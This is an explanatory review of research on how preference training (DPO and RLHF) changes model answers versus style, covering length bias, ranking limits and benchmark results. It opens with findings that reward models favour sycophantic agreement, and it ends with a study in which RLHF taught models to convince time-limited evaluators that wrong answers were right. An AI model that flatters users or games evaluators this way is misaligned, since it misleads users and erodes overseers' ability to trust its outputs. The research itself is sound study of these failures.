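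Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts which way answers shift. For questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the rest. The same reasoning applies to training, although choosing among samples is not itself training. A version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the model before that training.

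The relation between length and correctness should be measured among responses to the same question, because comparing across questions can mislead. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions to each of many mathematics problems from two small reasoning models. On the harder of two problem sets, wrong solutions averaged over 6,000 tokens and correct ones under 3,000, largely because hard problems lead to both long solutions and mistakes. The relation was much weaker when they ranked the ten solutions to each problem by length. Accuracy peaked somewhere between the shortest and the fourth shortest, then declined. They then trained a model to prefer shorter solutions whether or not they were right. Correct solutions became 10–25% shorter, with little loss of accuracy.

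### Same answer, different rationale

The DPO loss shows the same effect in a single training pair. As before, π is the model in training and π_ref the starting model. A response's probability is the probability of its rationale times the probability of the answer given that rationale, so its logarithm splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \log \pi(r\mid x) + \log \pi(a\mid x,r).$$

The loss for a pair is −log σ(*M*), where the margin *M* measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. If the preferred rationale *r*⁺ and the rejected rationale *r*⁻ both lead to the same answer *a*, then

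$$M = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^-\mid x)}\right] + \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x,r^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x,r^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(a\mid x,r^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x,r^-)}\right].$$

The first bracket concerns the rationales, and the second the answer. When training starts, π equals π_ref, so both brackets are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred rationale by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10. The margin becomes 2 and the loss drops to 0.13, while the second bracket stays at zero. If the preferred rationale has 200 tokens, an increase of 10 makes each token only about 5% more likely on average.

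The preferred response can also add little to the second bracket. Once a solution to the pen problem has reached 4 × 2 = 8, the model is almost certain to write £8. Raising the probability of £8 from 99% to 100% adds only 0.01 to its log-probability.

Training can also lower the loss by making £8 less likely after the plain rationale, which is worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one, including its valid steps and correct answer. When the developers of the Ling models wanted to repair only formatting, they used pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting, and computed the loss only on the formatting tokens so that training would not penalize valid reasoning (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025). *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that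 the probabilities of the two responses often rise or fall together, and uses this to explain why reasoning can deteriorate when DPO favors shorter solutions. In one of its example pairs, both responses solve an equation with the same algebra in different words.

When both responses in a preference pair give the same answer, the pair provides no direct information about which answer is right. Shapira and colleagues make the equivalent point about reward models. In their idealized setting, a reward model can learn to reward a feature only from comparisons between a response that has the feature and one that lacks it.

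Such pairs can still change answers indirectly. The overall probability of an answer adds up the ways of reaching it,

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_r \pi(r\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,r),$$

so it shifts if the rationales that become more common lead to different answers from those that become rarer. Training that favors factoring *x*² = 5*x* over dividing by *x*, for example, can correct the answer when a question asks for the smaller root.

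Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on four sets of paired mathematics answers, one for each combination of right and wrong. Training on each set, including the one in which both answers were right, raised the model's accuracy from about 71% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The gains are small, but they can't all come from learning which final answer to prefer.

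### Why responses get longer

Length is the most familiar change in wording after DPO. Raters' taste for longer responses is one cause, and Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the loss itself is another. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred response *y*⁺ and the rejected response *y*⁻, and find that the sizes of the two derivatives have the ratio

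$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(y^+\mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(y^-\mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi(y^+\mid x)}.$$

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. At 0.9 per token, a 100-token response has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and a 200-token response has a probability of less than 1 in a billion. This makes the derivative of the loss with respect to the preferred response's probability far larger when that response is the longer one, and Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that training then pushes the model strongly toward it. When the rejected response is longer, training mainly suppresses it, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter one more likely. The model therefore learns, on balance, to write longer responses.

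The derivation has a gap. Training changes the model's parameters, and a small change in a parameter moves a response's probability by an amount proportional to that probability. The tiny probabilities cancel, leaving the gradient that Raheja and Pochhi give, which is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^-\mid x).$$

Both responses have equal weight here, whatever their probabilities. Length still matters because each log-probability is a sum over tokens. Making every token 1% more likely adds about 1 to the log-probability of a 100-token response and about 4 to that of a 400-token response. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, explains more simply that the margin grows with the number of tokens, so it partly reflects length instead of quality.

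Long responses have lower log-probabilities, but DPO measures each response against the starting model, so that difference cancels before training begins. The difference therefore doesn't support the opposite bias, toward short responses, that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests.

The remedy that Liu, Bai and colleagues propose, LD-DPO, doesn't depend on their derivation. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter response, *ℓ*, and gives the rest of the longer response a weight α between 0 and 1:

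$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i\le \ell}\log p_i+\alpha\sum_{i>\ell}\log p_i,$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th token given those before it. With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with α = 0 the extra text has no effect. The best values for the three chat models they tested were between 0.3 and 0.6, which suggests that some of the extra text was useful. A long solution usually ends with its answer, so the method also gives less weight to the answer in the longer response.

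The researchers trained six models on 60,000 preference pairs. They measured response length on prompts from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Starting model | Tokens: before → DPO → LD-DPO | Average accuracy (%): before → DPO → LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 → 266 → 208 | 50.5 → 50.7 → 51.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 → 487 → 449 | 53.5 → 53.9 → 53.9 |
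| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 → 235 → 144 | 58.5 → 58.8 → 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 → 393 → 308 | 69.2 → 68.9 → 69.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 → 204 → 155 | 67.7 → 67.2 → 67.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 → 437 → 356 | 72.6 → 72.5 → 72.9 |

The base models had supervised fine-tuning before preference training. DPO made responses 8–41% longer and changed average accuracy by less than 0.6 points. LD-DPO's responses were 8–39% shorter than DPO's, and its accuracy was less than a point higher. When an LLM judge compared each model's responses with those of a GPT-4 model, LD-DPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than DPO in all six cases.

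This matches the worked example's prediction of a large change in wording and a small change in accuracy. The evidence is indirect because length and accuracy were measured on different prompts, and averages can hide changes that cancel out. On ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, the Llama 3 base model's score fell from 52.8% to 48.9% after DPO, but only to 51.4% after LD-DPO.

A more common remedy divides each response's log-ratio by its length, as the developers of *Limite 1B* did, but results vary. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding this step to its own method significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks. The Ling developers tried a different length correction and found that plain DPO did better, particularly in mathematics and code.

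### What a ranking leaves out

In the worked example, polish dominated because it earned ten times as much reward as correctness. A preference label records only that one response won, whether for neater headings or for avoiding a dangerous mistake, so it doesn't show which quality deserves more reward.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study how much harm this can do. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in pretraining, plus a way of choosing among them, and assume that post-training changes only how the model chooses. They also assume unlimited, error-free preference data.

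Their introductory example has three questions and three strategies, A, B and C. The model can't tell the questions apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The example leaves some of the values as variables, and these numbers fit it:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
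| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF follows this rule in such a situation, so RLHF picks A. Strategy C never comes first, but it is better overall because it does nearly as well as A on two questions and far better on the third. If C were worth only 0.1 on each question, the rankings would be the same but A would be the right choice, so rankings alone can't distinguish the two cases.

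The main theorem extends this to any pretrained model and any method of learning from rankings. For each, there is some set of values for which the best model that post-training could have produced is better than the one it does produce by a factor of at least

$$c\sqrt{m},$$

where *m* is the number of strategies and *c* is a constant. The result holds when possible questions far outnumber the strategies and the distinctions that the model can draw between questions.

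The theorem is a worst-case result: it proves that a bad set of values exists, but not that real tasks resemble it. Nobody can count the strategies in a real language model to calculate the loss. The theorem also doesn't rule out learning correct answers from preferences. If a model could choose a strategy separately for each question, always picking the top-ranked one would be best.

Noisy labels can supply some of the missing information. If raters choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, how often a response wins shows how much better it is. Earlier work has proved that preference learning can succeed under that assumption, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that real disagreement between raters is so informative. They also prove an even larger worst-case loss for a version of the model in which a response's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total value. In that version,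 raters choose between responses worth 1 and 0.1 on one question at the same rates as between responses worth 0.01 and 0.001 on another, so the labels don't show which question matters more.

To connect the theory to reasoning, Zhao and colleagues looked at backtracking, in which a model stops to check or revise its work. Backtracking wastes space on an easy problem but can help solve a hard one, so it could be a strategy like C. The researchers took 50 competition problems from MATH and 50 questions from LiveBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten responses to each. Where possible, they paired a correct solution that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, chose between the two. It was given either detailed instructions like those for InstructGPT's raters or a short request to pick the better response.

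| Pair | Instructions | MATH: direct / backtracking preferred | LiveBench: direct / backtracking preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Detailed | 78% / 22% | 52% / 41% |
| | Short | 94% / 6% | 70% / 30% |
| Shortest of each | Detailed | 72% / 28% | 56% / 44% |
| | Short | 78% / 22% | 70% / 30% |

The judge favored the direct solution in every condition. Choosing the shortest solution of each type reduced the gap on MATH but did not remove it. With at most 50 pairs per dataset, the narrower gaps on LiveBench could be due to chance. The study used no human raters, who might be either more or less tolerant of visible checking than the judge.

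The judge's choice is reasonable for any one of these pairs, since both solutions are right and the direct one is easier to read. But training on many such choices could teach a model to avoid backtracking. If backtracking helps on harder problems, accuracy would then fall, as in the first row of the earlier table, where the preferred style goes with wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

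Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters not to penalize backtracking, or to declare a tie unless one response is much better. Their more general proposal is to add a few numerical scores, such as flags for especially bad responses or ratings of how much better the winner is. An existing result from voting theory shows that the worst-case loss stays below a fixed factor, however many strategies the model has, if the number of scores grows with the square of log *m*. The scores have to reflect real value, however, and the paper leaves open how to collect them.

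In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the pairs twice, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that fits the amounts. On new pairs, the two models agreed with people's preferences at about the same rate (51.1% and 51.6%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the pairs by whether the responses differed in substance or in style. Using the amounts raised agreement from 44.8% to 47.2% on substance and lowered it from 66.7% to 55.6% on style. This shifted the balance toward substance, as intended, but both models still agreed with people less than half the time on those pairs.

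## What happens to answers when models are preference-trained

Published scores from open models include cases where preference training improved a model's answers, made them worse or left them unchanged. In some runs, chat ratings jumped while mathematics scores fell slightly. In others, mathematics scores rose by more than ten points. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the preferred responses were better reasoned than the rejected ones or only better presented.

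### Scores after each training stage

The Allen Institute for AI has published scores for two families of models, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, after each stage of training. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded answers a program could check. Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of thought before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers without one. The figures below come from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and from Ettinger and colleagues, and are listed in the order of the three stages.

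| Test | Tülu 3, 405B | Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions, such as word limits) | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 |
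| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, rated by an LLM judge) | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 |

The two projects ran some tests differently, so scores are comparable only within a column.

Preference training came closest to changing only how answers look in Tülu 3. DPO raised the model's length-adjusted chat rating by 19 points, while its MATH score fell by 3.5 points and its PopQA score hardly changed. Its exam and instruction scores also rose by two to three points, so the change wasn't only in appearance. Reinforcement learning then raised its MATH score by 7.4 points and its chat rating by only 1.6.

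DPO had mixed effects on Olmo 3 Think. It lowered the model's MATH score by two points but raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, from 69.6% to 74.6%. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 67.8% to 75.1%. Ettinger and colleagues found that when the same model repeats a test, its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on MATH and 0.5 on the AIME, so chance is unlikely to explain the change on either of those tests. The 0.1-point change on MMLU is within the noise.

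Preference training improved many of Olmo 3 Instruct's answers. Its MATH score rose by 14.5 points and its AIME score rose from 6.7% to 23.5%. The 32-billion-parameter version gained about as much on MATH, rising from 74.4% to 86.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised that version's MATH score to 93.4%, while its chat rating fell from 69.7% to 59.8%, so better answers can come with lower chat ratings.

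The Tülu 3 result resembles the SOS-Bench runs, in which DPO raised the scores given by an LLM judge far more than it improved knowledge. All these figures are averages, so they can hide individual answers that changed in opposite directions. They also leave out moral questions, which have no answer key.

Earlier work had pointed to the training data as a cause of uneven results. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) among the studies that found DPO more sensitive to data quality than PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF.

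### What separates the two responses

Ettinger and colleagues changed the source of the preference pairs while developing Olmo 3 Instruct. In their older method, an LLM judge rated responses from several models. They first switched to a newer judge and stronger response-writing models, then made sure that weak models always contributed some responses, and finally used the lowest-rated response as the rejected one. They also tried pairs that needed no judge, in which a large model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one.

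| Preference pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GPQA (hard science) | MATH | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 23.8 | 67.6 | 30.2 | 65.5 | 17.9 | 83.2 |
| Updated judge and stronger models | 47.5 | 67.6 | 31.5 | 72.2 | 14.7 | 80.8 |
| With weak models added | 44.4 | 68.4 | 33.9 | 71.6 | 18.2 | 81.9 |
| With the lowest-rated response rejected | 47.0 | 68.5 | 34.4 | 72.6 | 19.1 | 82.3 |
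| Large model over small model | 46.1 | 68.7 | 35.5 | 79.1 | 22.0 | 78.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-over-small pairs | 49.8 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 80.0 | 21.1 | 83.0 |

With the updated judge and stronger models, the chat rating doubled, but the exam score didn't change and the programming and instruction scores fell. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the responses were good, so there was little meaningful difference between the two in each pair. Making the rejected responses worse raised every score in the table except the chat rating, which stayed about the same. Training on a judge's choices between two good responses can apparently teach a model what judges like without teaching it much else.

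Using preference data on a subject does not necessarily improve a model's scores in that subject. Adding more programming prompts to the Olmo 3 preference data lowered programming scores. Lambert and colleagues tried preference pairs written for mathematics and programming, and neither set raised the scores it was meant to raise.

Their pairs for instruction following did raise IFEval scores. For one set, they asked GPT-4o to relax one requirement in a prompt, then used a good response to the new prompt as the rejected response, since it would break the original instructions. This set clearly raised scores. For another set, they ran a program to confirm that the preferred response met the requirements, but did not check the rejected one. That set raised the score by only one point. The sets also used different prompts, but the result fits the idea that a pair teaches a requirement best when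 only one response meets it.

### Changing only the digits

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) built pairs that differ in correctness but not in presentation. They took 7,473 school mathematics problems with worked solutions from the GSM8K dataset and split each solution into steps. The preferred response was the correct next step. To make the rejected response, they replaced every digit in that step with a random one and left the words unchanged. In the pen problem, the preferred step might be "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs" and the rejected one "57 ÷ 8 = 1 packs".

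Both steps have the same tokens up to the first changed digit, so those tokens contribute equally to the two log-probabilities and cancel out in the DPO margin. This is useful because the model can't lower the loss by favoring headings, length or a confident tone when the two responses don't differ in any of them.

Lahlou and colleagues also had weaker language models write the rejected steps, then randomized the digits in those steps too. They trained Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, and tested it on new GSM8K problems, AQuA (algebra questions) and ARC (school science questions).

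| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 31.5% | 76.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.4% | 30.7% | 75.6% |
| DPO, correct step with random digits rejected | 58.9% | 35.0% | 76.0% |
| DPO, step by Llama-7B rejected | 56.1% | 30.7% | 77.1% |
| DPO, step by Gemma-2B rejected | 53.7% | 29.9% | 75.9% |

Training on the random-digit pairs produced 46 more correct answers than supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and 11 more on AQuA's 254. The gain on AQuA is too small to be sure of the size of the effect. Training on solutions from AQuA instead raised the AQuA score to 37.4%. Every version of the method that the researchers tried on a second model, Mistral-7B, also improved its GSM8K score.

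All three DPO runs took their preferred steps from the same GSM8K solutions, so the rejected steps probably explain much of the difference between them. The runs did not use exactly the same steps, though, because the random-digit data left out steps without digits and the Gemma-2B data left out steps for which Gemma-2B did not respond in the requested format. Training on the Gemma-2B data left the model slightly worse than no training, and tripling the number of Gemma-2B steps lowered its GSM8K score further, to 51.4%. This may be because Gemma-2B words its steps differently from the GSM8K solutions, so the model can lower the loss by learning to recognize the wording without attending to the numbers.

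Better arithmetic may not explain all of the gains from random digits. In the pen problem, "57" is wrong because the question said twelve, so the pair may teach the model to copy numbers correctly instead of dividing correctly. Either skill would produce more correct answers.

### Wider gaps in reasoning quality

Real preference pairs usually differ in many ways at once. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues varied how much the two math solutions in each pair differed. A 3-billion-parameter model always wrote the rejected solution, while increasingly capable models, with up to 49 billion parameters, wrote the preferred one. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs.

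Widening the gap between the two models had little effect on mathematics scores, perhaps because the trained model was already good at mathematics. Scores in science and programming rose steadily, although the training data contained neither.

To find out what had changed in the pairs, the researchers had an LLM judge rate the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The average difference in step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before, grew from 0.96 with the weakest preferred model to 2.08 with the strongest. The differences in accuracy of calculation, use of the given facts, choice of strategy and conciseness grew too. Because all five grew together, this experiment can't show which of them caused the gains.

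Lee and colleagues then trained only on the pairs with the largest difference in one quality at a time. The top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as all 16,500, and choosing pairs by step coherence gave the most consistent results. But 87% of the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence were also in the top 1,000 for choice of strategy, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Lee and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers is harder to interpret. All four training sets raised mathematics accuracy slightly, including the one that preferred wrong solutions to right ones. In science, models trained on sets with wrong rejected solutions scored about 57.2%, and those trained on sets with right rejected solutions scored about 56.7%. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from the final answer. The comparison supports the claim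 about the final answer better than the claim about reasoning quality, which it did not control. The researchers also kept the best-performing version of each model from late in training, which could account for part of a gain of one or two points.

### Better preferred responses or a bigger gap

Pan and colleagues separated the quality of the preferred response from the size of the gap. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. These are some of the results with about 42,000 prompts:

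| Preferred / rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.7 | 76.8 | 62.1 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| Best / second best | 33.6 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| Second worst / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 |

Pan and colleagues also compared datasets with a similar quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, but differing in how good the preferred responses were. Better preferred responses raised the chat rating by 7.1 to 8.7 points and the GSM8K score by 0.7 to 2.8. When they kept the preferred responses the same and widened the gap by choosing worse rejected ones, the chat rating rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points and the GSM8K score fell by 0.1 to 0.3. They conclude that the quality of the preferred response matters most.

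Here "quality" means a score from a Skywork reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models trained on Skywork data favored lists and longer text, so the "best" responses may have scored highest partly because of their formatting and length. This would help explain why the chat rating nearly tripled while GSM8K and MMLU rose by three or four points at most.

*PORT* also suggests a limit to this conclusion. Its preferred steps always came from the same solutions, yet the model scored five points lower on GSM8K when the rejected steps were written by Gemma-2B than when they contained random digits. Part of that gap may come from differences in which steps each dataset kept. But the kind of mistake in the rejected response may matter a good deal, even if giving that response a lower rating adds little.

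The studies also seem to disagree about whether DPO does more than imitation. Pan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the best responses worked almost as well as a form of DPO that used the model's own current responses as the rejected ones (79.5% and 79.7% on GSM8K). But when Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 Think on the preferred responses alone, its average score fell from 70.3% to 64.5%, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9%. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern with preferred solutions from a weak model.

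The models' starting points may explain the difference. Olmo 3 Think had already learned from better examples than the preferred responses, so copying the preferred responses made it worse. It could still learn from how those responses differed from much worse ones. A model that has not yet reached the level of the preferred responses can improve just by copying them.

### Whether the form of reasoning can raise accuracy

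Presentation and accuracy are hard to separate completely because some ways of presenting an answer, such as writing out the reasoning, also help a model find it. Lahlou and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know whether a chain of thought helps by breaking a problem into parts or by giving the model more computation.

Olmo 3 Instruct offers some evidence that part of the gain in mathematics depends on writing longer responses. In a fifth of its unfiltered preference pairs, the preferred response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. When Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data, the model's responses became much shorter, and it scored lower on MATH and the AIME after DPO. The model with shorter responses did better after reinforcement learning, however, possibly because it could fit more useful reasoning into the 8,000 tokens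 allowed for each response.

Training on reasoning can also improve a model whose responses no longer show that reasoning. The researchers trained one version of Olmo 3 Instruct on long chains of thought before teaching it to respond concisely. It scored 3.3 points higher on average than it did without the first step, although its responses were hardly longer and showed no trace of the long format. This was supervised training, not preference training, but it shows that examples of reasoning can teach a model more than how to format its responses.

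### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. In that study, 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant. If the hypothesis is right, one might expect post-training to change only a model's style.

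*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that alignment mostly changes the first tokens of a response and the tokens that mark its style. This seems to support the view that preference training improves the look of reasoning without changing the answer. But changing even one early token can change the answer. If a model starts its response to *x*² = 5*x* with "Factor" instead of "Divide", it will find the root *x* = 0, which it used to miss.

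Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the debate has suffered from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". They replace them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

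*T* is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's parameters, and *P* a program that can use them. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the parameters. If a short program is enough to reach the target score, the model already contained most of the information the task required. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on that length.

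The experiments covered three models on mathematics, translation and instruction following. On some of these tasks, programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Pretrained models could also reach high scores, but their best results often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same scores.

Under this version of the hypothesis, adapting a model takes little new information, but the model's answers can still change. A short program that takes a model from failing school mathematics problems to solving them would count as superficial, even though it changes most of the answers. Critics of the original hypothesis, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can accept that finding, since a model may contain an ability that takes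 a lot of training to bring out.

Ettinger and colleagues argue that DPO did more than bring out existing abilities in Olmo 3 Think, because it raised how often the model solved an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model could now solve problems that had been beyond it. But DPO could also have raised this rate by making the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, which would still make more of its answers correct. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32, and raising its success rate to 3% brings that chance to 62%.

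### When answers stay the same

A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to identify the conditions under which preference training leaves answers alone. Let *q*⁺ be the distribution of preferred responses in the training data and *q*⁻ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently and training fully minimizes the DPO loss, then

$$p_1(y\mid x) \propto p_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q^+(y\mid x)}{q^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

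A response becomes more likely if it is more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't accurately describe how people choose.

Suppose a model's responses to a question are polished 30% of the time and correct 60% of the time, and the two are unrelated. In the training data, 80% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones are polished, again regardless of correctness. With β = 1, training raises the share of polished responses to 72%. What happens to the answers depends on the rest of the data:

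| Preferred responses that are correct | Rejected responses that are correct | Model's correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 70% | 50% | 78% |
| 30% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% | 39% |

In the second row, nearly all the training responses are correct, but the model's answers don't improve because the rejected responses are correct as often as the preferred ones. In the fourth row, most of the preferred responses are wrong, but accuracy rises because the rejected ones are wrong even more often. This matches the finding that pairs from two weak models can improve a stronger one. Real training uses limited data and stops well before the loss minimum, so actual gains are much smaller.

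Answers are most likely to stay the same when correct answers are equally common among the preferred and rejected responses, and when the preferred style is unrelated to accuracy in the model's own responses. Data in which a judge compares several good responses can come close to meeting both conditions. In the Olmo 3 experiment with the updated judge, the exam score stayed at 67.6% while the chat rating doubled. But the MATH score rose by almost seven points, possibly because longer written reasoning helps with calculation more than with recalling facts.

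Even if preferred and rejected responses are correct equally often, that doesn't guarantee how training will affect answers, as Lee and colleagues' tests on four sets of pairs show. A developer with an answer key can still check the balance in a dataset before training. If 15 of 100 pairs have a correct answer only in the preferred response and another 15 only in the rejected one, the labels don't favor correct answers overall. If the counts are 25 and 5, the labels favor correct answers.

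## Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people

Preference training can change how many people believe a wrong answer without changing the answer itself. Researchers measure this by asking people to judge a model's responses from before and after training, then comparing those judgments with the correct answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It found that RLHF made two small models better at convincing people but hardly any better at their tasks. Other researchers later examined the code and found that the reading task left out most of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. They dispute how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

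### How the experiment worked

The reading task used questions from QuALITY about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and then argued for it. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

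Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The human reward depends on whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct. The training reward, which RLHF optimizes, is an automatic substitute for that person's judgment and may share its blind spots.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. For the programming task, they rewarded a solution if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

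Both models had 7 billion parameters and went through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

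### What people accepted

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

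Each additional approval adds an error if the program is wrong and removes one if it is correct. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4 while correctness was almost unchanged, so nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The same calculation gives a similar result for the general reward. With the task-specific reward, errors rose much more than approvals, which implies that evaluators also accepted fewer correct answers. Their error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss, partly because being unsure about a correct answer counted as an error.

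Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

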